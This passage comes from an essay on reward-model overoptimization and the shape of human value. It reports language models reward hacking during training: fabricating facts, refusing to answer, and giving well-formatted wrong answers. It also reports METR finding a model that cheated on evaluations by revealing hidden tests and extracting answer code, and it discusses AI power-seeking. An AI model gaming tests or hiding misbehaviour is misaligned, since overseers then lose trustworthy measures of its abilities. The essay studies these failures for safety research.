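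In the paper's experiments, this rule prevented every fall but lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The robot example shows why the rule loses reward. Even if the developers know the exact angle, the rule stops the robot when its day is full, whichever proxy it uses. This prevents V from falling to 10 with the first proxy, but also from rising to 20 with the second. The guarantee fails if the true angle is larger than the developers think.

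### Where the peak lies in newer models

The pattern also appears in models other than GPT-3 and in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments standing in for V.

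Four experiments from 2026 used newer models. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3 models to satisfy lists of grading criteria. A cheap language model judged the answers during training, and a stronger model from another company served as the gold judge. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained models to write stories. Their gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, optimized models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters with a KL penalty and averaged the scores of two gold models. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tracked a legal-reasoning model on questions with known answers, so it needed no gold model.

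| Experiment | Where true value was highest | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, science, 8B model | about step 200 of 600 | fell from 67.5% to about 46% |
| Yang and colleagues, medicine, 8B model | about step 240 of 600 | fell from 31.2% to an average of 28.2% over steps 400 to 600 |
| Raychev and colleagues, stories, 4B model and 4B reasoning judge | about step 320 of 460 | fell from 803 to 501 Elo points |
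| Wang and colleagues, one run with a 1.7B model | step 370 of 600 | stayed flat |
| *Better Call Reward*, legal questions | step 15 of 476, the first of three early checkpoints | accuracy fell from 50% to 33% by step 45 |

(Elo is a rating based on pairwise comparisons. On the usual scale, a gap of 302 points means that the higher-rated version should win about 85 percent of them.)

The peak comes at different points in different experiments, and a developer couldn't use a safe number of steps from someone else's experiment because steps differ in size. Distance from the starting model isn't a reliable guide either. The legal model's KL divergence was less than 0.001 at step 15 and still only about 0.007 at step 45. It had learned to avoid committing to an answer, and this small change ruined its accuracy.

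More capable models may also reach the peak sooner. In Raychev and colleagues' runs with a reasoning judge, the two smallest models peaked near the end of training, the 4B model peaked around step 320, and the 8B model peaked around step 130. Gao and colleagues found no such effect, but they compared only two sizes and measured the peak by distance rather than by steps.

Wang and colleagues' result is the most reassuring in the table because the gold score never fell by more than 0.10 standard deviations from its peak across their main runs. Still, between 41 and 66 percent of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score, including nearly all of the gain after the plateau. They attribute the plateau to the KL penalty, and in an exploratory run a weaker penalty led to a larger loss than stronger ones.

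Too strong a restraint also does harm. Raychev and colleagues varied how strongly training kept a model close to its starting point. Across the settings they tried, this restraint did more harm than good. In the data they analysed, the gold rating peaked at 357 points with the strongest setting and 1,122 with the weakest.

### Whether better reward models remove the fall

Larger reward models help. In the story experiments, enlarging the judge from 4 to 14 billion parameters raised a 4B writer's peak rating from 1,488 to 1,719 when the judges gave verdicts without reasoning first. But a more accurate judge did not always train a better writer. Judges that reasoned first agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of stories, yet the writers they trained reached a lower peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. Those writers' ratings also fell further after the peak, by an average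 of 130 points compared with 60 for writers trained by judges that didn't reason first. During one reasoning judge's own training, the version with 79.2 percent accuracy trained a better writer than a later version with 82.3 percent.

Accuracy on a fixed set of stories measures how often a proxy misjudges stories from the base distribution. As the language model changes, it writes stories unlike those in the set, and the judge's errors on these new stories could matter more. Raychev and colleagues consider this a possible explanation, but their experiment could not test it. The two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained.

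More preference data raises the peak gold score, but with steeply diminishing returns. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, then found the n, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold score for each proxy. That score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

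They had predicted this from a simple model in which each possible answer has its own normally distributed true value, independent of the others. If σ is the standard deviation of those values, M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence allowed, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, the expected gain over the starting model is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

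The first limit holds because a small divergence allows only mild selection. The second holds because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers and give no information about the rest. If p is 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the second limit by only 37 percent.

The same formula gives the amount of data needed to make use of a larger divergence. With p still equal to 1, a divergence of 10 requires about 11,000 comparisons, but a divergence of 100 requires more than 10^43. If the base distribution almost never produces the best outcomes, no feasible number of comparisons would identify them in this model. The model is pessimistic in one respect, since real reward models can learn from one answer how good a similar answer is, but the dispute is about how far they can do so in extreme states.

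Averaging several reward models reduces the errors specific to each one. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a proxy is close enough to the true reward on average over the base model's answers, the gains from optimizing it carry over to the true reward. It also proves that averaging brings a proxy closer to the true reward. But averaging can't remove errors that the models share. If the models share half of their error variance, averaging ten of them reduces the total variance by 45 percent, and adding more models can't reduce it by more than 50 percent.

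Shared errors occur in practice. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that ensembles worked better when their members had differed since the start of pretraining, but that some kinds of exploitation persisted because every member made similar mistakes. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model trained on the combined verdicts of several evaluators improved at grade-school maths at first. With further training, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, as had happened with a single evaluator.

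Developers can also retrain the proxy on new labels as the language model changes. If k rounds of retraining divide the distance d equally, and α and β stay the same, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an additional gold score of βd log k. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested retraining in simulations with a gold model. Each round reduced the loss, but the improvements began to level off after three rounds and the loss never disappeared.

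Yang and colleagues changed the proxy at each training step by ignoring a random 30 to 50 percent of the grading criteria, so that a trick that satisfied one criterion would not always be rewarded. On the science questions, ignoring about half the criteria reduced the 8B model's fall from 21.5 points to 16.4. None of these methods removes the fall, though each makes it smaller or later in at least some settings.

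### What the gold score misses

The gold model is also a proxy. Gao and colleagues give an example with the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, the one with the highest proxy score was a sponge, which is correct and had a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it was a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was a pothole, described as a weakness in a road that lets water in. The pothole's gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's, even though it is a worse answer.

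The story-writing experiment has a similar problem. In the group with 4B models as both writer and judge, 94 percent of the stories at the peak of one highly rated run began with the same line. Raychev and colleagues also had a different judge compare the two training methods. The method the gold judge preferred won 42 of 80 comparisons, too close to half to confirm the preference.

An average score can also miss the loss of one ability. Wang and colleagues separately tested their models on 300 factual questions. One proxy rewarded displays of diligence, so models trained on it learned to explain how to look up an answer without giving one. After optimization, one model's share of correct answers fell from 35 to 2 percent, and its share of unanswered questions rose from 21 to 98 percent. The average gold score on ordinary prompts did not drop comparably.

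This resembles the theorem about unmentioned features. Neither of Wang and colleagues' proxies rewarded correctness, but correctness collapsed only when a rewarded behaviour nearly replaced answering. The other proxy rewarded confident details. Models trained on it still answered 30 to 35 percent of the questions correctly, down from 35 to 41 percent, but they invented facts about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in at least 97 percent of tests. So which unmentioned feature suffers depends on what the proxy rewards.

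For the legal and mathematical questions, the researchers compared the answers with known solutions, and accuracy still fell. The falls in gold score on those questions therefore can't be dismissed as illusions caused by a gold model that misjudges unusual answers. These cases are the firmest evidence that true value can peak before the proxy does.

### When a model exploits the test itself

Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might fail once models were capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately. In June 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found how much this kind of behaviour can affect a measurement when it tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't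 measure it*).

In METR's tests, the model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using methods the task ruled out. In one task it submitted code designed to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The estimate of the model's ability therefore depended on how METR scored those attempts.

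| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Here the proxy is passing the tests, and the true value is being able to do the task as intended. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. It may also overestimate that ability, because any cheating METR missed still counts as success.

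This is an evaluation, so it doesn't show a score rising while true value falls during training. But the standard experiment assumes researchers have a separate, reliable measure of V, and METR had to construct one by detecting rule violations. METR found it reassuring that the model misbehaved openly enough to be noticed. If later models appeared to misbehave much less, METR would worry that they had only learned to hide it.

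### How large the losses are

The experiments support P3 for learned proxies but provide little support for P4. Yang and colleagues' 8B and 4B models both lost about a third of their peak scores on science questions. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, a gold score of zero means the answers are as good as the starting model's, so losing all the gains would not make them worthless. The model that stopped answering factual questions lost 94 percent of its correct answers. This is close to a total loss of one useful ability, but users could still look up the answers.

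The experiments also test P1 and P2 only weakly. Most of the runs lasted a few hundred steps, and several limited how far the model could move. Optimization produced answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, but each answer was only text, and the worst available text does limited damage. P4 concerns an agent that can rearrange the world, and the worst states it could reach may be far worse than a bad answer. Extending Gao and colleagues' curve to such an agent would mean assuming that the same α and β apply to a different set of options, and the experiments give no reason to think they do.

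## What changes if human value is concave, bounded or satiable

The main reply to P4 is that a world may be nearly as good as the best one even with far less of the good things. The strength of this reply depends on whether V is concave, bounded or satiable.

### Three different properties

Value is concave if each further unit of a good adds less than the last, bounded if it has an upper limit, and satiable if a modest amount of resources is enough to nearly reach that limit. Satiable value is therefore always bounded, but none of these properties otherwise implies another.

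Suppose a trillion units of some good are available and an optimizer provides only a million of them. The last column of the table shows what share of the best achievable value those million units give, for six ways value could depend on the amount x.

| Value of x units | Concave | Bounded | Satiable | Share secured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | no | no | no | 0.0001% |
| √x | yes | no | no | 0.1% |
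| log(1 + x) | yes | no | no | 50% |
| x/(x + 10^12) | yes | yes | no | 0.0002% |
| 1 − e^(−x/1,000) | yes | yes | yes | practically 100% |
| 0 below 1,000 units, otherwise 1 | no | yes | yes | 100% |

(The last row is like a bridge, which is worthless until it reaches the other bank.)

Concavity alone doesn't determine how much of the value a given fraction of the resources secures. If having none of the good is worth zero, concavity guarantees at least the same fraction of the value, but in the table the fraction secured ranges from almost none to almost all. A bound alone doesn't determine it either. In the fourth row, the limit is so far off that value is nearly proportional to x over most of the relevant range. The reply to P4 works only if value is satiable, or at least levels off as quickly as a logarithm does.

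This matters because some reasons for believing in a bound have nothing to do with satiation. Neth mentions that unbounded utility functions cause trouble in decisions under uncertainty. A gamble that pays 2 units with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on has an infinite expected payoff, so an agent with linear value would give up any fixed number of units for it. This is a reason to think value is bounded, but the bound could be arbitrarily high.

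### One world, four value functions

In the earlier example, a world has x units of happiness and y units of beauty, subject to 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and the proxy counts only happiness. The next table compares the proxy's optimum with a moderate state that uses 8 of the 20 units of resources. It gives each state's value as a share of the best feasible value, on a scale where the value at (0, 0) is set to zero. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), is an S-shaped curve that never exceeds 1.

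| True value V | Proxy's optimum (4.25, 0) | Moderate state (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 64% | 60% |
| σ(x + y) | 97% | 97% |
| xy | 0% | 36% |
| (1 − e^(−x))(1 − e^(−y)) | 0% | 80% |

The best state is about (3.32, 3.32) in every row. With the sigmoid, the reply to P4 works as intended. Both states have much less happiness and beauty combined than the best one, but this hardly lowers their value. In the last row V is also bounded, and the moderate state is good for the same reason. But the proxy's optimum is still worthless, because no amount of happiness makes up for having no beauty.

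Raising the resource limit from 20 to 1,025 makes the contrast clearer. The best state then contains about nine units of each feature. The moderate state's share of the best state's value drops to 22 percent under x + y and 5 percent under xy, but it is still 96 percent under the sigmoid and 75 percent under the bounded product. The proxy's optimum remains worthless under both products. A bound therefore limits the loss from having too little overall, but not the loss from lacking a good that V requires.

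It also makes a difference whether the limit applies to the total or to each good. Suppose happiness and beauty each have their own limit, and V adds the results:

V = (1 − e^(−x)) + (1 − e^(−y))

The moderate state now gets 90 percent, but the proxy's optimum gets only 51 percent, down from 64 percent when neither good had a limit. Happiness contributes nearly all it can long before the optimizer stops producing it, and the extra happiness can't make up for the missing beauty. With ten such goods and plenty of resources, optimizing a proxy that included only one would achieve about a tenth of the value. The result with the sigmoid is reassuring partly because it depends on the assumption that enough happiness can replace beauty altogether.

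Anyone who relies on satiability to reject P4 therefore has to show that the proxy's optimum contains enough of each needed good, as some do. For example, the proxy that includes both features but gives happiness double weight keeps 93 percent of the achievable value under xy and 98 percent under the bounded product. Preserving a needed good can also require giving up very little of another. At the happiness-only optimum, giving up 0.03 units of happiness would add half a unit of beauty and raise the bounded product from zero to 42 percent of its maximum, but an optimizer that gives beauty no weight won't make that trade.

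### What a bound changes when outcomes are certain

The sigmoid compresses the differences between states without changing their order. Neth proves that Actual Balance still holds under any rescaling of V that preserves the order, and that Minimal Balance still holds under any rescaling that leaves the best states the same. So bounding V does not change whether maximizing happiness misses the best state, or whether it leaves the world worse than it was at (3, 3).

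The same is true of the agent's own goal. An agent that maximizes σ(x) and knows the results of its actions chooses (4.25, 0), just as it would if it maximized x. Only a ceiling that creates ties could change this. If the goal is the smaller of x and 2, the agent may choose (2, 4), where x + y is 90 percent of its maximum, but has no reason to prefer it to (2, 0), where x + y is 30 percent of its maximum.

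Even if the order is the same, the difference between 64 and 97 percent matters in decision theory because it affects choices between gambles. Under x + y, a certain (4.25, 0) is as good as a 64 percent chance of the best state, with (0, 0) otherwise. Under the sigmoid, it is as good as a 97 percent chance of the best state, with (0, 0) otherwise. Given a choice between a certain (2, 2) and an 80 percent chance of the best state, with (0, 0) otherwise, someone should take the gamble under x + y and refuse it under the sigmoid.

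On this reading, P4 is partly about how much risk would be worth taking to get the best future instead of the one the proxy produces. People who think goodness has a scale independent of gambles can reject this reading, but they then need another account of what makes one difference in value larger than another.

### Why diminishing returns are also a reason to fear proxies

Separate limits on happiness and beauty made the proxy's optimum worse. Stuart Armstrong argued in 2019 that diminishing returns are part of the reason people fear Goodhart outcomes. He imagines a robot that can move one square per turn along a row of three. It assigns a 50.1 percent probability to a goal that awards a point for each turn on the left square, and 49.9 percent to one that awards a point for each turn on the right. To maximize its expected score, it goes left and stays there forever.

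Suppose that, before anyone knew the probabilities, each goal was equally likely to come out ahead. Someone who wanted the robot on the right should then have accepted a policy of pursuing only the more probable goal, even though it feels wrong that a gap of 0.2 percentage points should make the second goal irrelevant. Over 100 turns, this policy would give them an even chance of nearly 100 points, or about 50 on average. If the robot instead walked back and forth to be fair, it would spend half its time on the middle square, and they would get about 25.

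Armstrong then adds mildly diminishing returns. After n turns on a square, the next turn there is worth 1/(log n + 1) points instead of 1, and the robot discounts later points. The best policy now keeps returning to both squares forever, as long as neither goal has a probability of zero. Each extra turn on the left is worth less, so eventually a visit to the right is worth more. Armstrong concludes that if human preferences were linear, and various other problems were solved, there would be no reason to fear Goodhart outcomes. People fear them because they know that a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun would not be as good as one with both.

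The other problems are still serious. Armstrong thinks the most important is that a learning process may give the correct goal far too low a probability or leave it out altogether. A proxy can then do great harm even if value is linear rather than concave. For example, if V = x + 100y, x + y ≤ 5 and the proxy is x, maximizing the proxy achieves only 1 percent of the possible value.

A balanced outcome can also be best when value isn't concave. In a variant of Armstrong's example, the robot can reach a square that is worth 0.7 points by one goal and 0.5 by the other. Its expected score there is about 0.6, which beats the 0.5 it expects from a square that serves only one goal, so it compromises even though both goals are linear. The same happens in the world of happiness and beauty because each further gain takes more resources than the last. Half the resource limit produces 78 percent of the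 maximum happiness, which is why x + y is highest when both features are present.

Diminishing returns can also set in too slowly to help. If the robot gives the right-hand goal a 10 percent probability, and there is no penalty for crossing, it should stay on the left for about 3,000 turns before its first visit to the right. If the probability is 1 percent, the robot should stay for more than 10^42 turns. The theorem that it visits both squares infinitely often is true in both cases.

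A reader of Armstrong's argument objected that an AI might struggle to learn how quickly returns diminish, and that a mistake would bring back a milder form of the original problem. The reader also suspected that averaging over the possible rates would not work, because the slowest rate would dominate. For example, suppose an AI thinks that the value of a good is equally likely to be √x or log(1 + x). At a trillion units, the first is a million and the second is about 28, so the average is practically half of √x, and the AI behaves as if it had never considered the logarithm. Putting the possible value functions on a common scale would help. Armstrong recommends this for a related problem, in which an AI neglects goals that are hard to achieve, but he notes that every standard method introduces small distortions.

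Armstrong's robot also has no way to find out which goal is right. An AI that can gather evidence usually shouldn't commit to its current best guess, whatever the shape of the goals.

### Values that are only partly satiable

The fast-growing function dominated the average because it kept growing after the other had nearly stopped. The same thing happens inside a value system that combines a satiable part with an insatiable one. Carlsmith grants that the most resource-hungry part may eventually determine how an AI uses its resources, but he considers it a further assumption that an AI has such a part.

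Suppose an agent can divide a trillion units of resources between two uses. Spending a units on the first gives it 0.99(1 − e^(−a)), which levels off quickly. The second is linear and gives it 0.01 if it receives the whole trillion. The agent should spend on the first until one more unit would do as much good in the second:

0.99e^(−a) = 0.01/10^12

This gives a ≈ 32, so the agent devotes about 32 units to the part that provides 99 percent of its value and the rest of the trillion to the part that provides 1 percent.

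This agent would use its resources much as a pure maximizer would, but it would behave quite differently when it had to gamble them. With 32 units it already has 99 percent of the value it could ever get, so it should risk them for the whole trillion only if its chance of success is above 99 percent. An agent with purely linear value should accept any chance better than about one in 31 billion. A satiable part of an AI's values could therefore matter a great deal to whether it would try to seize power, even though it would hardly affect what the AI did with the resources afterwards.

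What such an agent would do for people depends on what its satiable part is for. If the 32 units go to things people need, and human value is satiable too, the outcome might be close to the best one by human standards. If human value also has a linear part, people would miss out on nearly all the value that part could add, because the agent would spend the rest of the trillion on its own linear part.

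The result also depends on fixing the linear part's total contribution at 1 percent. Suppose instead that each unit adds a fixed 0.001, so that

V = (1 − e^(−a)) + b/1,000

where b is the amount spent on the linear part. With a trillion units, the linear part can provide about a billion and the satiable part at most 1. A world that met every satiable need and did nothing else would have a billionth of the achievable value. Adding a satiable part to a linear one therefore doesn't make the whole satiable, and the weights decide whether a comfortable world counts as nearly perfect or nearly worthless. Which weights are right is a moral question.

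### Training with a bounded or concave reward

Developers can choose the shape of U but not of V. Several groups have trained language models on bounded or concave rewards to see whether this limits the damage from optimization. Their results bear on P1, since training pushes a model less strongly toward extreme scores when the reward flattens out, but they are not evidence about the shape of human value.

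Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, replaced the usual reward r for an answer with

u = log σ(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the reward of an answer that is good enough. Well below this point u rises almost in a straight line with r, and above it u levels off toward a maximum of zero.

This rescaling preserves the order of the answers to a given prompt, so it would make no difference if developers sampled several answers and kept the one with the highest reward. But training with a KL penalty spreads probability over many answers, so the size of each difference matters, much as it does in gambles. Suppose one answer has a 99 percent chance of being preferred to the reference answer, and another has a 99.9 percent chance. With a penalty weight of 1, training on r multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the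 first by about 10, while training on u multiplies it by about 1.01. The smaller shift seems wiser, because a learned reward model probably can't tell two such answers apart reliably.

Wang and colleagues trained small versions of PaLM 2, a Google language model, to be helpful or harmless. At every distance from the starting model, the models trained on u beat it more often than the models trained on r did, according to two separate judges. The models trained on u also relied less on tricks that the reward model scored highly, such as formatting answers as lists or telling people to consult a professional.

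The results depended on where the reward began to flatten. When Wang and colleagues used one reference value for every prompt, the results were worse than with the ordinary reward. They explain that if the reference value is too low, the reward flattens while answers are still poor, and if it is too high, the transformation has no effect. For helpfulness, they had to estimate a value for each prompt from 64 sampled answers.

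*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of reshaping a reward. It recommends a reward that has an upper limit and rises quickly at first, then gradually flattens. Its own method uses σ(r − r_ref). After one pass through the training data, a separate language model judged the model trained with each reward against the starting model. The table shows how often it preferred the trained model, adjusted for answer length. An unchanged model would score 50 percent.

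| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.1% |
| Clipped to a range around its running average | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% |

The unmodified reward ruined the model, and the sigmoid prevented this. Clipping also keeps rewards within a range, but it failed completely. That range moves with the average, so it may not restrain a model whose rewards keep rising. The log-sigmoid, which had done well in the earlier experiments, left the model slightly worse than it started.

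Fu and colleagues report that the sigmoid did little to improve the best version of the model reached during training. Its main benefit was that the model stayed good for longer, so developers did not have to stop training at exactly the right moment. They attribute much of the benefit to limiting very large rewards, which destabilize the critic, a second network that predicts future reward during some kinds of training. The sigmoid helped less with a method that has no critic. They leave open how quickly a reward should flatten, the same difficulty that Armstrong's reader raised.

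### When a model needs several things at once

Bounding each reward does not stop a model from sacrificing one goal for the others. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models on maths problems using the sum of three rewards, each between 0 and 1, for a correct answer, the right format and a suitable length. In one run, the total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 between steps 35 and 40, while the accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had learned to give short, well-formatted wrong answers, which score 2 out of 3.

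This failure differs somewhat from the one in the world of happiness and beauty, because a short, well-formatted and correct answer would earn all 3 points, so the model could maximize the total without giving up accuracy. It got stuck because format and length are easier to learn than accuracy, and once nearly every answer was wrong, it had few correct ones to learn from. The effect also varied by model. Training on the fixed sum lowered average accuracy on three maths tests from 56 to 38 percent for a Qwen3 model but raised it from 8 to 16 percent for a much weaker DeepSeek model.

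Yuan and colleagues improved on this by repeatedly giving more weight to whichever rewards were low, unstable or no longer improving. The Qwen3 model's accuracy then rose to 61 percent, although it followed the format less often than under the fixed sum. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) similarly reduces an objective's influence as its average score nears the maximum. Both methods add diminishing returns to a plain sum.

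Another option is to combine the rewards like the product xy. Wang and colleagues did this by adding their transformed rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so an answer scores well only if it is probably good in both respects. For example, adding the ordinary rewards gives the same score to an answer with a 90 percent chance of beating the reference on each property and an answer with a 45 percent chance on one and 99 percent on the other. The product of the probabilities is about 1.8 times as high for the balanced answer. If judgments about the two properties are independent, that product is the chance of beating the reference on both. Models trained this way beat the starting model in both respects more often. The advantage appeared even when training had barely changed the model, so it didn't come only from preventing over-optimization.

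Some developers apply the same idea to checklists, where a judge marks an answer against a list of criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that in the usual weighted sum, a model can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones, even though the total can't exceed 1. With ten equally weighted criteria, an answer that fails only the critical one still scores 0.9. The paper considers grouping criteria so that an answer gets credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the total by a score of 0 or 1 for each hard constraint, so a single violation reduces the reward to zero.

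A well-shaped reward helps only if the model acts on it. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in simple simulations lasting 100 steps. In one, the models divided up to ten units per step between two objectives, each with a logarithmic reward, and were penalized if the totals diverged. In others, they had to keep one or two quantities within a target range, where too much was as bad as too little. The models received a separate score for every objective after each step.

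The models often behaved sensibly for tens of steps, then began to maximize one objective and ignore the rest, even though this lowered their rewards. But the researchers did not train the models on these rewards, ran only ten trials of each simulation per model, and identified many of the failures by reading the logs. Both models are also small and old, so the result may not apply to current systems. It does show that an agent given a concave objective can fail to behave as though it had one.

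None of these ways of combining scores protects something that no score measures. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model trained on checklists that rewarded complete answers more directly than they penalized wordiness, irrelevance or factual errors. Strong judges using the checklists preferred the model's answers after training to its answers before, but the same kind of judges preferred the earlier answers when they compared them as a whole, without the checklists. A veto would have helped only if the checklists had included the missing qualities.

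## Whether moderately good futures come close to the best ones

One objection to P4 is that human value is satiable. Training experiments can't show whether it is, so the objection needs support from moral philosophy. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues that the objection is probably wrong, after describing a future that makes it attractive. The essay is part of a series by the research organization Forethought on how to improve the futures in which humanity survives.

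### Common-sense utopia

The future they call common-sense utopia has a hundred billion people living at any time, all wonderfully happy. Everyone can do almost anything that doesn't harm others and can choose among many cultures. Bargaining has replaced war, nature on Earth has recovered, and animals and artificial beings suffer very little. This society never spreads beyond the solar system.

On a linear view, value is proportional to the resources that people put to good use. A civilization from Earth could eventually reach about 10^22 stars. A society like common-sense utopia around every star would then be about 10^22 times as good as just one, so a single common-sense utopia achieves almost none of the possible value. A 0.001 percent chance of the vast civilization, with human extinction otherwise, would be about 10^17 times as good as a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Most people find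 this absurd, which is the best reason to think that value levels off as resources grow.

Moorhouse and MacAskill set the value of extinction at 0 and the value of the best feasible future at 1, where "best feasible" means the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A mostly-great future is worth more than 0.5. A moral view is fussy if mostly-great futures are very unlikely by its standards, say below 1 percent, assuming that humanity survives and that people try no harder than they do today to bring about whatever is best. A view is more easygoing if such futures are more likely by its standards.

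### Why gambles measure value

Goodness has no obvious unit, so Moorhouse and MacAskill measure a future's value by comparing it with gambles. A future has value p if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with probability p of the best feasible future and probability 1 − p of extinction.

This works only for moral views that can consistently compare every pair of gambles, so it excludes views on which some extreme futures have no definite ranking. It also concerns only which prospect is better, which doesn't settle what anyone should do. Someone could hope for the gamble to happen and still think it wrong to impose the risk on others.

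A bigger difficulty is that people may dislike the gamble either because the vast civilization isn't 10^22 times as good, or because nobody should risk a wonderful future for a tiny chance of one that is. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, note that philosophers disagree about whether goodness has a scale independent of gambles. If it does, a person could think goodness is linear and still refuse the gamble because they are averse to risk. Moorhouse and MacAskill's definition would count this person's view as bounded, so common-sense utopia could count as near-best even though the person thinks it achieves almost none of the available goodness.

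### Bounded value and fanaticism

Refusing such gambles has drawbacks too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1 percent, so each looks like a good deal. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years with a probability below 10^−21, and dies that night.

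Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value gambles is reckless, timid or non-transitive. On a reckless theory, any sure thing is worse than an arbitrarily tiny chance of some large enough payoff. On a timid theory, sometimes no increase in the payoff, however large, justifies a tiny extra risk. On a non-transitive theory, A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. The proof starts with a sure thing and lowers the probability of winning in small steps. If the theory isn't timid, a large enough increase in the payoff makes up for each step. If it is also transitive, the tiny chance of a huge payoff at the end is better than the sure thing at the start, so the theory is reckless.

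If people should maximize expected value, a theory is reckless when value has no upper limit and timid when it has one. Suppose x more years of happy life are worth 1 − e^(−x/100). The dying person should then accept the first three trades, which lead to 1,000 years, and refuse the fourth. A thousand years provides more than 99.99 percent of the possible value, so nine thousand more aren't worth a 0.1 percent reduction in the chance of getting anything. Beckstead and Thomas find timidity implausible for many goods. They are especially sceptical that badness has a limit, because further years of suffering don't seem to become less bad.

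*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) argues for accepting the reckless verdict. In one of its cases, a donor with $2,000 can save one person from malaria or fund research that will almost certainly fail but has a tiny chance of making a vast number of blissful lives possible in the far future. Wilkinson admits that preferring the research seems fanatical but argues that rejecting fanaticism is worse. For example, if the world's total value has an upper limit, the better choice can depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt, because new lives add less when past lives have already brought the total near that limit. Wilkinson's later paper, *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, defends a version of this argument against two recent critics.

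Wilkinson also thinks intuitions about small probabilities deserve little trust. He cites evidence that jurors are as likely to convict on a fingerprint match with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on one with a rate of 1 in a million. This only partly weakens the case for bounded value, because the case doesn't need tiny probabilities. On a linear view, a 10 percent chance of a society 20 times the size of common-sense utopia, with extinction otherwise, is twice as good as a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people would reject that gamble too, even though they understand what 10 percent means. They may still fail to grasp what it would mean for 20 times as many people to have wonderful lives.

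Moorhouse and MacAskill give another reason to distrust the intuition. People often believe that one more thing would make their lives almost perfect, then get it and find that much is still missing. People living in a common-sense utopia might likewise see plenty of room for improvement. But if people get used to whatever they have, their later dissatisfaction isn't good evidence of how much value is missing either.

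### What is good for people alive today

People who refuse the gamble may do so only because they don't want everyone alive today to die. To remove this reason, suppose everyone now living will have a long and happy life either way, and the choice affects only what comes afterwards. The options are a guarantee that common-sense utopia continues, or a gamble with a 10 percent chance of a society 20 times as large and a 90 percent chance that nobody is left. Anyone who still prefers the guarantee must have a reason other than the interests of people alive today.

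Value to existing people is probably satiable. Few people have a personal use for a second star, so common-sense utopia could give nearly everyone alive nearly everything they want for themselves. Impartial value gives equal weight to everyone who might ever exist, and there's no similar reason to expect it to level off once the people alive today have enough. If a larger civilization wouldn't make those people better off, they might never notice its absence. Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument is about impartial value, so even if it is right, common-sense utopia could be close to the best outcome for people alive today.

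If V includes both kinds of value, how good common-sense utopia is depends on their weights, as it did for the agent whose values were partly satiable and partly linear. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse considers someone who would be satisfied if their own corner of the universe went as they wished and the rest contained nothing morally repugnant. He thinks such views are harder to defend than they first appear but "not totally doomed".

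### Value as a product of factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even in a rich world where everyone is content, a single mistake could lose most of the future's potential value. A society might treat conscious software as property. It might fill the universe with blissful machines that have no autonomy or knowledge, or with identical lives if diversity matters. Serious wrongs have often been hard to see. For example, people in many past societies took slavery and the subjugation of women for granted.

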